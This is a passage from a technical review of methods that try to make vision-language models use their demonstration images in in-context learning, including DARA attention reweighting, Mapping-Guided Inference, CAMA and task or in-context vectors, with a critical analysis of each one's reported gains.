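DARA, short for Dynamic Attention Reallocation, is the method that Chen and colleagues (2025) published with TrueMICL. It multiplies the attention scores of image tokens by learned factors before the softmax turns the scores into weights. If S is the matrix of scores, in which column j holds the scores that all tokens give to token j, then

S′ = SF and output = softmax(S′)V,

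where F is a diagonal matrix of factors. All the tokens of one image share a factor. The paper's main text sets the entries for text tokens to zero, which would turn all their scores into zeros, but its pseudocode changes only the image columns. In practice, then, text tokens keep a factor of 1.

DARA gives each attention head in the first layer its own factor for each image position. With four demonstrations, a query image and 32 heads, there are 5 × 32 = 160 factors. They all start at 1, and training on the 30 support items of one TrueMICL task adjusts them to make the correct answers more probable. The rest of the model stays frozen. Chen and colleagues also tried DARA in deeper layers, which added parameters and gave similar accuracy.

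A factor above 1 doesn't always increase attention. Suppose a token can attend to one image token and one text token, and the factor is 1.3.

| Image score | Text score | Image weight before (%) | New image score | Image weight after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26.9 | 1.3 | 33.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 26.9 | −1.3 | 21.4 |

The two rows start with the same weight because a softmax depends only on the difference between scores, which is 1 in both. Multiplying by a factor above 1 raises a positive score and lowers a negative one, so the same factor raises the image's weight in the first row and lowers it in the second. Within a single image, such a factor favours tokens that already had high scores over those with low ones.

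Chen and colleagues read factors above 1 as amplified attention, and they report that the demonstration images consistently received such factors. The example shows why the factors alone can't establish that attention to those images increased. The measured rise in attention to image tokens, from 28% to 46.7%, is better evidence, but it covers both the demonstration images and the query image, which has its own factor.

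They also describe the result as selective and context-aware, because one head learned a factor of 1.27 for the second demonstration and another learned 1.32 for the fourth. That description seems generous, since each factor is tied to a position in the prompt and stays fixed after training, whatever the images show. The demonstrations were also chosen at random, so the fourth is no more informative than the second on average.

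The published training settings don't fit these factors. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001, five passes over the data and one update for every four examples. Thirty examples would give about 38 updates, and the Adam optimiser typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update. Factors that start at 1 would therefore typically reach no more than about 1.04. To reach 1.32, the researchers probably recombined the 30 items into many more prompts or used different settings.

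### What DARA gained

DARA improved the average TrueMICL score of all three open models. The table gives averages over the seven tasks with four demonstrations.

| Method | Qwen2-VL (%) | Idefics3 (%) | Phi-3.5-Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no training | 77.7 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| Demonstrations with similar images (RICES) | 79.7 | 43.4 | 47.1 |
| Very small LoRA | 80.2 | 45.4 | 48.7 |
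| DARA | 83.0 | 48.7 | 52.8 |

DARA's average gains over random demonstrations are 5.3, 6.7 and 8.2 points. One task, naming film characters, accounts for between a third and a half of each gain, and without it the averages are 4.1, 4.0 and 5.4 points. DARA raised scores on that task by 13 to 25 points, but the very small LoRA did almost as well, and the two tied at 96.0% on Qwen2-VL. So that part of the gain doesn't require a method aimed at images. The clock task stayed hard, with the score on Qwen2-VL rising from 31.0% to 37.3%.

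DARA beat the small LoRA in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and task. However, Chen and colleagues had shrunk this LoRA to bring its size closer to DARA's, by applying it only to the query and key projections of the first layer and freezing most of its entries. The comparison clearly favours DARA on efficiency. On operator induction with Qwen2-VL, a LoRA with 2,252 parameters brought no improvement, and one with 11,264 roughly matched a DARA with fewer than 225.

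The results are different with a full-size LoRA, which has millions of parameters. These averages exclude the characters, for which Chen and colleagues report no full-size result.

| Model | No training (%) | DARA (%) | Full-size LoRA (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 76.7 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Idefics3 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 40.7 | 46.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 |

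Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA raised Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision by more than 30 points, while DARA raised them by 4 and 5 points. If low attention to images in the first layer were the main obstacle, correcting it with DARA should have produced more of that gain. LoRA's large gains don't show that the models use demonstration images better, since a model trained on one task can learn much of that task in its weights. DARA still added 1.3 to 1.7 points on top of the full-size LoRA.

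Chen and colleagues present DARA mathematically as a restricted form of LoRA. For a given prompt with token matrix X, they derive new key weights that would have the same effect as the factors,

W_K′ = X⁺FXW_K,

where X⁺ is a pseudoinverse of X. (This is the simplest of a family of solutions.) But these weights depend on X, so they change with every prompt, while LoRA learns one update and applies it to all prompts. The researchers acknowledge this. The derivation explains how the two methods are related, but it doesn't make one a special case of the other in practice.

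When Chen and colleagues made half of the heads ignore text tokens completely, the models produced unstable, incoherent output. More attention to images is therefore not always better, since the heads also need the text to write a sensible answer. A gentler control would have been more informative. Setting every image factor to a value such as 1.2, without any training, would show whether the learned values matter or whether any modest increase in attention to the images would be enough.

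### Does the extra accuracy come from the demonstration images?

Chen and colleagues tested models without demonstration images only before DARA training. They did not remove or shuffle the images after training in either the main experiments or the appendix, so their results don't show how DARA changes the models' dependence on the images. Qwen2-VL already gained 36.7 points from demonstration images on TrueMICL before DARA training. It is unclear where DARA's additional 5.3 points come from.

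Some results fit the intended explanation, that DARA helps models use the demonstration images. On VQAv2, where those images hardly matter, Qwen2-VL scored 79.1% with and without DARA. On GQA, A-OKVQA and COCO, its scores changed by at most 0.6 points. If DARA mainly helped models see the query image, it might also improve answers to ordinary visual questions, though photographs and simple diagrams may not benefit equally. A more detailed prompt, which told Qwen2-VL to learn the operation on the numbers from the demonstrations, changed no task's score by more than a point, so the model wasn't just missing an instruction.

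The transfer results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained the factors on one task and tested them on the others. Most gains were between 0 and 4 points, and the largest was 4.67. Factors trained on Sudoku raised outlier detection by 2.7 points and CLEVR counting by 3.0, while factors trained on operator induction raised them by 3.7 and 3.3. Qwen2-VL solves 88% of the Sudoku puzzles without any demonstrations, so training on Sudoku should do little to increase attention to the demonstration images. Because it helped nearly as much as operator induction, the benefit may come from attending more to images in general, including the query image. The evidence is weak, though, since each task has 100 test items and each of these gains amounts to only two to four questions.

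DARA's design would make it easy to test whether its gain comes from the demonstration images. After training, one could reset only the query image's factors to 1, then reset only the demonstration images' factors. If the gain remained after the first change but disappeared after the second, it would come from the demonstration images. Shuffling those images would then show whether the gain depended on their pairing with the answers.

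### Where the rule goes missing

DARA treats neglect of the images as a shortage of attention at the start of the network, but Wang and Li place the problem much later. On their odd-one-out task with four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.6% when the shapes were shown in pictures and 88.4% when they were described in words. Without demonstrations, it did slightly better with pictures (45.2% against 38.8%). They take this as a sign that the gap comes from difficulty using the demonstrations, not from difficulty seeing the shapes.

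The zero-shot comparison is weak evidence because the task is ambiguous without demonstrations. The correct answer is a colour for half of the questions and a shape for the other half, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. A model that always names the colour can't score above 50%, however accurate its perception. Two of the four models scored exactly 50.0% on the text version. This low ceiling could easily hide a moderate difference in perception until demonstrations remove the ambiguity.

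Wang and Li then measured, layer by layer, how much the token for a demonstration's answer, such as "green", attends to the odd shape in that demonstration's image. This attention is scattered in the early layers, concentrates on the right object in the middle layers, and spreads out again later. The same pattern appears when the model answers the query wrongly. They also marked the relevant image regions by hand for 50 everyday questions. In the middle layers, those regions received roughly three to nine times as much attention as the rest of the image.

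By contrast, the last token of the query barely attends in the middle layers to the demonstration answers or the objects they are based on. It attends to them strongly only in later layers, when the answers' attention to those objects has weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the model builds the rule in the middle layers but does not reliably transfer it to the query.

Information from the image may remain available even after attention to the image fades. Once the answer token has gathered that information, its hidden state can hold it without further attention to the image, and the query can retrieve it from there in a later layer. Huang and colleagues' small networks, which learned well from context, worked this way, with one head storing information at the label and a later head retrieving it. A delay between the two steps is therefore normal.

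Attention to the right object is also weak evidence that the model has formed a rule. When processing the word "green", the model may attend to a green shape simply because the word matches the colour. To form the rule, it must also identify green as the colour of the odd shape and not of the majority.

### What the uniform-attention test can establish

Wang and Li tested for cause and effect by replacing the model's attention over image tokens with a uniform distribution, which gave every part of a picture equal weight.

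| Model | No demonstrations (%) | Four demonstrations (%) | Four, with uniform image attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6 | 78.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

They conclude that precise attention to visual evidence in the middle layers causes the gain from demonstrations. The test shows that the models need precise attention to images, but not that they need it in the demonstrations or in the middle layers, because the description doesn't say that the intervention was limited to either. If it also flattens attention over the query image, a model could have learned the rule and still be unable to pick out the odd shape.

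The scores fit that alternative fairly well. Three of the models scored between 45% and 52%, about what they would get by guessing between the two colours or shapes in the query picture.

Gemma-3-27B's score of 0% suggests that the intervention broke the model's ability to answer at all, or changed its output into a form the scorer couldn't match. A model that had lost only the benefit of its demonstrations would still name plausible colours or shapes and sometimes be right by luck. If the intervention damaged this model, it may have done some general damage to the others too.

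A narrower test could isolate the mechanism by flattening only the attention from each demonstration answer to its own image, leaving attention to the query image unchanged, and comparing the effect in the middle layers with the effect in the same number of early or late layers. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* is more careful about causation. It notes that a shift in attention doesn't establish what causes an error, and relies on masking tests to identify the cause.

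### Mapping-Guided Inference

Wang and Li also based a method on their account, Mapping-Guided Inference (MGI), which needs no training. It finds the layer where attention from the demonstration answers to their images is most concentrated, then steers the query's attention toward the same spots.

Let a(i, ℓ, h) be the attention from the answer in demonstration i to the tokens of its own image, in layer ℓ and head h, rescaled to sum to one. MGI chooses the layer with the lowest total entropy:

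ℓ* = argmin_ℓ Σᵢ Σₕ H(a(i, ℓ, h)), where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Entropy is low when attention falls on a few tokens and high when it spreads over many. It doesn't measure whether the tokens receiving attention are relevant, so a layer that attends mostly to an irrelevant patch would also have low entropy.

In the main text, the next step adds this pattern to the query's own attention in later layers. If b is the attention from the query's last token to the same image, then

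new b = b + λ · a(i, ℓ*, h),

followed by rescaling so that all weights sum to one. The appendix explains that this worked less well and that the experiments used another rule. For each image, MGI selects the tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention from the answer, multiplies the query's attention to them by λ, and leaves the other tokens alone:

new bⱼ = λbⱼ if aⱼ > 1.5 · mean(a), and new bⱼ = bⱼ otherwise.

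Suppose an answer spreads its attention over four image tokens as 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.375, so only the first token qualifies. If the query gives that token a weight of 0.004 and λ is 2, the new weight is about 0.008. Adding the pattern with λ = 1 would instead raise the weight to 0.504 before rescaling, and the additions for this one image would halve the query's attention to everything else in the prompt.

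The additive version can easily overwhelm the model, while the multiplicative one does little where the query hardly attends to the demonstration images. In Gemma-3-12B, Wang and Li measured query attention of about 0.001 to the demonstration answers and their visual evidence even in the late layers, so doubling it would still leave it very small.

The gains are correspondingly slight. These are the scores with four demonstrations, before and after MGI:

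| Model | Outlier detection (%) | Clock math (%) | Operator induction (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 → 70.2 | 63.5 → 64.5 | 77.6 → 77.9 | 48.1 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.5 → 78.5 | 74.1 → 74.5 | 97.9 → 98.3 | 52.7 → 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.9 → 73.9 | 66.9 → 66.9 | 47.9 → 48.3 | 48.4 → 49.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.6 → 79.5 | 76.6 → 76.9 | 70.0 → 70.3 | 48.4 → 49.3 |

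The first three tasks have 290 test questions each, so one question is worth 0.34 points. In six of the twelve comparisons on these tasks, MGI gained one question. In four it gained about three, and in two it gained nothing. No score fell, which suggests there may be a tiny effect. But the largest gain, 1.1 points, came on OK-VQA, whose questions a model can understand without demonstrations.

Varying λ barely changed accuracy on outlier detection, which stayed between 67.9% and 69.0% for every value from 1 to 5. At λ = 1, where the method changes nothing, accuracy was 68.3%. The best setting in the sweep was slightly below the 69.1% that the main results give for the same model without MGI. Wang and Li chose λ = 2 from the sweep and a stronger λ = 6 for ordinary visual questions. Finding the sharpest layer also adds 876 milliseconds per query, which more than doubles the roughly 800 milliseconds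 that a short answer otherwise takes.

Wang and Li fairly describe MGI as an exploratory probe. They also count its results as causal evidence that weak transfer holds the models back, but a gain of one to three questions can't support that claim. The small gain doesn't refute their explanation either, because the intervention may have been too weak to transfer the rule to the query.

### The re-test on Qwen3-VL-8B

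Shabtay and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen3-VL-8B to compare them with MIME. Neither changed the average score over eleven tasks by more than 0.2 points. The scores below are for prompts that include each task's own question, averaged over one, two and four demonstrations.

| Task | Untrained (%) | DARA (%) | MGI (%) | MIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock math | 70.4 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 86.4 |
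| Operator induction (TrueMICL) | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Palindrome | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Outlier detection | 81.0 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 92.0 |
| Character classification | 50.0 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Invented object names | 60.3 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 83.1 |
| All eleven tasks | 69.8 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 77.6 |

The re-test doesn't really conflict with MGI's original results, because those gains were about a point or less and could easily be missed with different prompts and another model. DARA's results are harder to explain. It had originally raised Qwen2-VL's scores by 6 points on clocks and 13 on characters, but in the re-test its factors changed none of the eleven task scores by more than 0.7 points, so the average isn't hiding large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

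Prompt wording is the least likely reason, because DARA failed to help with either Shabtay and colleagues' generic instruction or the benchmarks' own questions. The number of demonstrations might matter more. DARA ties each set of factors to an image position, and the query image is fifth in a 4-shot prompt but second in a 1-shot prompt. Factors learned with four demonstrations would therefore treat the query image in a 1-shot prompt as a demonstration. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training separately for each number of shots. Shabtay and colleagues don't say whether they did the same in their re-test.

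A newer model might also respond differently, for example because its first layer already balances images and text well. MIME raised the same model by 16 points on clocks and 23 on invented names, so lack of room to improve can't be the whole explanation. Changes to attention might still help Qwen3-VL-8B. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) combines adaptive reweighting of attention scores with training and reports consistent gains on Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, though the training may account for all of the gains.

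That leaves the way DARA was trained, which Shabtay and colleagues describe only briefly in their re-test. They state that they used official Qwen3-VL implementations, but they don't say what data DARA was trained on, how many demonstrations were used in training, or whether each task had its own factors. In the original study, each task had its own factors, and factors borrowed from another task helped much less. A single set of factors for all eleven tasks should therefore bring a smaller gain than the original 5 points, though probably not zero.

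Too little training would explain a result of almost exactly zero. Under the published settings, with 30 examples and no recombination, the factors would stay within about 0.04 of their starting value. In the softmax example above, a factor of 1.04 raises the image's weight only from 26.9% to 27.7%. This explanation is a guess, but publishing the learned factors would settle it. ActICL, by Li and colleagues, guards against undertraining in its own DARA baseline by training it on six amounts of data and reporting the best result.

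On present evidence, DARA can give a modest benefit to a model from 2024 when tuned for a particular task. The re-test gives good reason to doubt that it works as a general add-on for newer models. It is weaker evidence against the original results because it used a different model and, apparently, different training. Running both training procedures on both Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL would help show whether the model or the training explains the difference in results. Shabtay and colleagues ran their corruption tests only on the untrained model and their own trained versions, so neither study measured DARA's effect on image dependence.

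Methods that shift attention toward the images may have a more basic limit. Li and colleagues, in their work on explicit rule induction, object that most of these methods overlook the model's ability to infer rules. A model that attends to the clocks can identify that the hands point to 3 and 4, but it still has to work out what connects those numbers to 12.

### CAMA reweights whole demonstrations

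Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMA*, took a different approach, which changes attention without training and without favouring images over text. CAMA stands for Context-Aware Modulated Attention. It raises or lowers the score of each demonstration as a whole, according to its similarity to the query and its position in the prompt:

new score = old score + λ_J log(J + ε) + λ_P log(P + ε).

To compute J, CAMA encodes each image and question with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and adds the two encodings. It then compares every demonstration with the query and rescales the similarities so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. The position term is P = ((N − position + 1)/N)ᵏ for N demonstrations, which favours earlier ones. The constant ε, set to one millionth, keeps the logarithm finite.

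CAMA adds logarithms to the scores, which multiplies each weight, before normalisation, by a power of J and a power of P. This avoids DARA's problem with negative scores. But the rescaling always gives the least similar demonstration J = 0. With λ_J = 0.73, the setting for Qwen2.5-VL on VQAv2, that demonstration's weight shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original value, while a demonstration halfway up the scale keeps 60%. In the layers where CAMA acts, it therefore almost removes one demonstration from every prompt, even if all of them are good.

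With eight random demonstrations, CAMA improved the average over six benchmarks for all four models:

| Model | Standard attention (%) | CAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Idefics2-8B | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.6 | 73.4 |

CAMA gains 2.5 points on average. SoFA, an earlier method that partly lets images attend to later images as well as earlier ones, gained 1.2. CAMA requires no training, but Li and colleagues tuned its settings for each task on 100 labelled examples, more than three times the size of DARA's support sets.

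Nearly all of CAMA's gain comes from its similarity term. When Li and colleagues used only the position term, accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks was only about 0.4 points above standard attention. The benefit also shrank when they first retrieved demonstrations whose images and questions resembled the query, falling from 2.5 points to 1.3 on VQAv2. CAMA works largely as a soft form of retrieval, reducing attention to poorly matched demonstrations already in the prompt.

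As with retrieval, it is therefore unclear whether the method helps through the images or the text. Li and colleagues didn't remove or shuffle the images. Five of the six benchmarks are ordinary question answering, which doesn't strictly need demonstration images. Neither does the sixth, CLEVR counting, which improved by 0.8 to 4.2 points. When the task is to learn a hidden rule, giving less weight to dissimilar examples could even do harm. Suppose the rule is addition and the example most like the query is "2 and 2, answer 4". That example also fits multiplication, which the less similar "3 and 5, answer 8" rules out.

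Researchers disagree about which demonstrations need more attention. CAMA favours the early ones, on the view that those nearest the query have too much influence. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* reports nearly the opposite for untrained models, which concentrate on the first demonstration image and neglect the later ones and the query. Both may be right, because CAMA concerns whole demonstrations, the other paper concerns their images, and the models differ. But a correction designed for one pattern would make the other worse.

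Tanaka, Nishimura and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Visual Neglect*, propose to let the amount of correction depend on the prompt. They define the value of the demonstration images as the information these add about the answer once the model has the text,

I(answer; demonstration images | text).

They prove that when this quantity is zero, ignoring the images is optimal under their objective, which rewards predicting the answer from as little information as possible. This agrees with the earlier argument about training on captions. Their algorithm estimates the quantity and raises attention to the images where the estimate is high. But the estimate has to come from some model's predictions. A model that can't learn the clock rule predicts the answer no better with the clocks than without them, so its predictions would make the clocks appear worth ignoring.

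## Do task vectors and in-context vectors carry what the demonstration images show?

Methods that reweight attention keep the demonstrations in the prompt, but other methods remove them and insert vectors into the model's internal state to imitate their effect, mainly to save computation. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) found that on Idefics2, a visual question takes 128 tokens by itself and 3,717 with 32 demonstrations, and the wait for the first token of the answer grows from 0.1 to 5.9 seconds. Once the demonstrations are removed, the model can use their images only if the vectors carry what the images showed.

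### Demonstrations as a shift

The idea follows from the attention formula. In one attention head, let q be the query vector of a token in the final question. Let K and V be the keys and values of the final question and its image, and K_D and V_D those of the demonstrations. Write A(q, K, V) for the output of attention over a set of tokens. Let Z be the sum of the exponentiated scores that q gives to the query's own tokens, and Z_D the same sum for the demonstration tokens. The softmax divides every exponentiated score by Z + Z_D, so the output splits into two parts:

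output = (1 − μ) · A(q, K, V) + μ · A(q, K_D, V_D), where μ = Z_D / (Z + Z_D).

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, rearrange this as

output = A(q, K, V) + μ · [A(q, K_D, V_D) − A(q, K, V)].

The first term is attention to the query alone. The second is a shift that the demonstrations add, which a vector could in principle add without them.

Suppose the values are single numbers and two tokens of the final question attend to the same demonstrations:

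| | Attention to the query alone | Attention to the demonstrations alone | μ | Output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 4 | +2 |
| Token 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 5 | −1 |

Adding 2 to both tokens reproduces the demonstrations' effect on token 1 but raises token 2, which the demonstrations lowered. Adding the average shift, 0.5, gives 2.5 and 6.5, whereas the demonstrations gave 4 and 5. The split is exact, but a fixed shift is an approximation because the real shift depends on which token is attending.

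The formula also doesn't show whether the shift has anything to do with images. If s is the visual share, the part of this token's attention to the demonstrations that goes to their images, then

A(q, K_D, V_D) = s · (attention to the images alone) + (1 − s) · (attention to the text alone).

When s = 0, there is still a shift, and it comes entirely from the text tokens. These tokens may have picked up some image content in earlier layers, which is the only way image content can reach the shift in Flamingo-style models such as IDEFICS-9B.

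### Multimodal Task Vectors

Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, extract the vectors without training the model. They run it on T prompts, each with a different set of demonstrations and a different query, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. Then they average each head's outputs over the prompts:

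mean output of head h = (1/T) · Σₜ zₕ(prompt t).

For question answering, the averages draw on 100 prompts with four demonstrations each, or 400 examples, more than would fit in one prompt.

The next step chooses which heads' outputs to replace with their averages. Each head starts with a random probability of being selected. For each of 100 further labelled examples, the method samples 32 sets of heads, overwrites the outputs of each set with the stored averages, and measures how probable the correct answer becomes. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then raises the probability of selecting sets that made the correct answer more probable.

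At test time, the method overwrites the output of each chosen head with the same values for every question, whatever the query image shows. The model therefore has to process that image through its other heads. In the derivation, the shift is instead added to what the head gets from the query.

Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, change both how the heads are chosen and what is inserted into them. They compare each head's output for a query with and without demonstrations, average the size of the difference over many prompts, and keep the 64 heads that change most. This cuts the search from 6,000 seconds to 88. They then group each chosen head's recorded outputs into 16 clusters and use REINFORCE to pick one cluster centre per head to insert. A cluster centre can preserve a pattern that the overall average would blur. But a head's output may change a lot because of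 the demonstrations' text, so the search doesn't favour heads that process images. Measuring the change between real and blank demonstration images would favour those heads.

### Vectors that training adjusts

Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, learn the vectors by gradient descent and keep the model frozen. LIVE stands for Learnable In-Context Vector. Each layer l gets one vector v and one weight α, and the method adds them to the layer's output h at every token of the query:

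h′ = h + α_l · v_l.

During training, the original model answers a question with 32 random demonstrations, and the modified model answers it with none. The loss is

L = KL(answer probabilities with demonstrations ‖ answer probabilities with vectors) + λ · (−log p(correct answer)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Because the demonstrations change at every step, the vectors should learn what different sets have in common.

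MimIC, the method of Jiang and colleagues, stays closer to the derivation. It adds a vector v inside every attention head and lets the size of the shift depend on the token:

output = A(q, K, V) + m(q) · v, where m(q) = e^{f(q)} / (e^{f(q)} + Z).

Here f is a small trained linear function that stands in for log Z_D. Training moves the hidden states in every layer toward those of the model with demonstrations, and the loss also uses the correct answers. In the example above, MimIC could shift the two tokens by different amounts, but not by +2 and −1, because m(q) is always positive and v has the same direction for both tokens.

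According to Ding and colleagues, *M²IV* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer one vector for its attention branch and another for its feed-forward branch. The loss has one term for imitating the model's outputs when it is given demonstrations, one for matching the correct answers, and one for the correlation between the two branches.

STAVE (Structured Task Adaptation via Embeddings), by Ding and colleagues, is the newest and simplest of these methods. It adds only two vectors, both before the first layer. A readout vector goes to the last prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". A context vector goes to the question, the query image and the other eligible tokens. STAVE trains on correct answers instead of imitating the model's behavior when it is given demonstrations, and it uses each question once with demonstrations in the prompt and once without.

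| Method | Where the vectors go | What training adjusts | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | The output of every layer | One vector and one weight per layer | Answer probabilities with and without demonstrations; correct answers |
| MimIC | Every attention head | One vector per head and a function for its size | Hidden states with and without demonstrations; correct answers |
| M²IV | Both branches of every layer | One vector per branch | Outputs with and without demonstrations; correct answers; the two branches |
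| STAVE | The input embeddings | Two vectors | Correct answers only |

### Questions and captions

The table shows results on tasks that a model can do without demonstration images. Jiang and colleagues report the scores for IDEFICS-9B, and Ding and colleagues report the others. The trained methods used 1,000 examples, and the few-shot rows give the best score for each task across the numbers of demonstrations tested.

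| Model | Method | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) | COCO (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-9B | No demonstrations | 29.3 | 30.5 | 63.1 |
| | 32 random demonstrations | 56.2 | 48.5 | 105.9 |
| | LIVE | 53.7 | 46.1 | 112.8 |
| | MimIC | 59.6 | 52.1 | 114.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | No demonstrations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 80.5 |
| | 8 to 32 demonstrations | 67.6 | 57.4 | 129.5 |
| | LIVE | 69.7 | 58.2 | 128.2 |
| | MimIC | 71.3 | 59.7 | 132.4 |
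| | STAVE | 73.4 | 61.0 | 134.2 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-7B | No demonstrations | 27.7 | 12.9 | 107.3 |
| | 8 to 32 demonstrations | 68.6 | 48.4 | 124.6 |
| | LIVE | 75.2 | 53.7 | 129.8 |
| | MimIC | 75.2 | 55.7 | 128.1 |
| | STAVE | 76.1 | 55.8 | 130.5 |

Trained vectors usually beat few-shot prompting, but they also learn from many more labelled answers. With 8,000 training examples, LIVE scored 58.5% on VQAv2, compared with 56.2% for the 32-shot prompts it imitates. When Peng and colleagues removed the correct answers from the loss, LIVE scored 54.8%. Imitation alone therefore recovered almost all of the benefit of the demonstrations, and training on the correct answers added another 3.7 points.

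That benefit seems to have been mostly format matching. A single random demonstration raised IDEFICS-9B from 29.3% to 51.4% on VQAv2, which is 22 of the 27 points gained with 32 demonstrations. A random demonstration can't teach the model much about the next photograph, but it does show that answers should be short. In Baldassini and colleagues' tests, the same model barely used the demonstration images for visual questions, so a vector that reproduces its behavior can carry very little benefit from them. The vector could carry more in captioning, where the images did help.

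Peng and colleagues also checked which words the LIVE vectors make most probable. The top ten include template words such as "Question", "Short" and "answer", as well as a question mark. The researchers interpret this as a summary of the whole task, in contrast with an extracted vector that mostly favoured "yes" and "no". The list may reflect both the template and the task, because giving a short answer is a large part of what VQAv2 rewards. But nothing in it suggests image content.

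MimIC only partly reproduces the effect of demonstrations on the model's hidden states. Jiang and colleagues measured the distance between the model's hidden states and those it has with 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2 the distance was 43.0 with no intervention, 33.8 with LIVE and 30.2 with MimIC. MimIC left about 70% of the original distance but was more accurate than the 32-shot prompts. Much of the demonstrations' effect on the hidden states is evidently unnecessary for these questions. The part MimIC does not reproduce may include details of particular demonstration images and a good deal of noise.

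Ding and colleagues looked most closely at what their vectors do. Without the vectors, LLaVA-Interleave answers almost every VQAv2 question with a piece of the prompt template. In Idefics2, the first token of the right answer often already ranks above those of the task's other possible answers, but the model almost never writes it. The readout vector makes the model answer, and its effect is largely the same for every prompt. The context vector changes how the answers rank, in ways that depend on the question and the query image. Ding and colleagues conclude that the two vectors mainly bring out answers the model already had.

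Their ablation supports this. When they dropped the prompts with demonstrations from training, the VQAv2 score fell by only 0.1 points on both models, and the caption score by 0.4 on Idefics2 and 2.0 on LLaVA-Interleave. Since training without demonstrations works nearly as well, demonstration images can explain little of the vectors' gains. The vectors are still trained on labelled images, which play a similar role, so a fuller test would also shuffle those.

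The extracted vectors look best on VizWiz. These are the scores for Qwen-VL-7B:

| Method | VizWiz (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 35.2 | 58.6 |
| 4 demonstrations | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| 8 demonstrations | 44.3 | 61.5 |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 45.6 | 62.0 |
| Sensitivity-aware vectors (Ma and colleagues) | 58.3 | 61.9 |

On OK-VQA, neither kind of vector beats an ordinary 4-shot prompt. Ma and colleagues report a gain of 7.3 points over the 4-shot prompt, but they measured that prompt at 54.6%, while Huang and colleagues measured it at 62.0%. On VizWiz, a prompt with 25 demonstrations reached 49.8%, more than standard task vectors made from 400 demonstrations, although larger versions of the vectors reached up to 56.4%.

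VizWiz is also the dataset where answer wording matters most. The prompts in this comparison already tell the model to reply "unanswerable" when a question has no answer, so the gains from the vectors can't come from introducing that word. The vectors could still have changed how readily the model uses it.

Another result makes it doubtful that the gain comes from using many examples. With VILA-1.5-8B, accuracy on VizWiz was 39.3% with four demonstrations in the prompt and 55.2% with standard task vectors, which drew on 400 examples. When Huang and colleagues extracted the vectors from one prompt with four demonstrations, accuracy was 57.4%. The method still used labelled examples to choose the attention heads, and that step may account for much of the improvement.

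### Fine-grained classification

Telling similar flowers or birds apart looks like a better test, because the differences are visual and hard to put into words. Huang and colleagues used 102 kinds of flower and 200 kinds of bird. Each prompt has one demonstration from each of two classes and a query image from one of those classes. Here the vectors are used in addition to the demonstrations, which stay in the prompt.

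| Model | Flowers, demonstrations only → with vectors (%) | Birds, demonstrations only → with vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 55.0 → 78.1 | 56.5 → 80.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 82.8 → 83.8 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 87.4 → 89.3 | 88.4 → 89.7 |
| Mantis-8B | 87.4 → 89.8 | 84.0 → 89.7 |

Qwen-VL gains more than 20 points on both datasets, from little more than the 50% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues extracted the vectors from 30% of the classes and tested on the other 70%. The vectors therefore can't contain pictures of the flowers and birds in the test, and must carry something that works for species that never appeared in the extraction prompts.

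The vectors probably either lead Qwen-VL to compare the query with the two demonstration images in the prompt or lead it to answer from its own knowledge of flowers. Comparing the images would be a real improvement in image use, though the image content would come from the prompt and not from the vector. Answering from knowledge is possible because every question in the published prompt code names both species and asks for the letter A or B, so a model that already recognises the species doesn't need the demonstration images.

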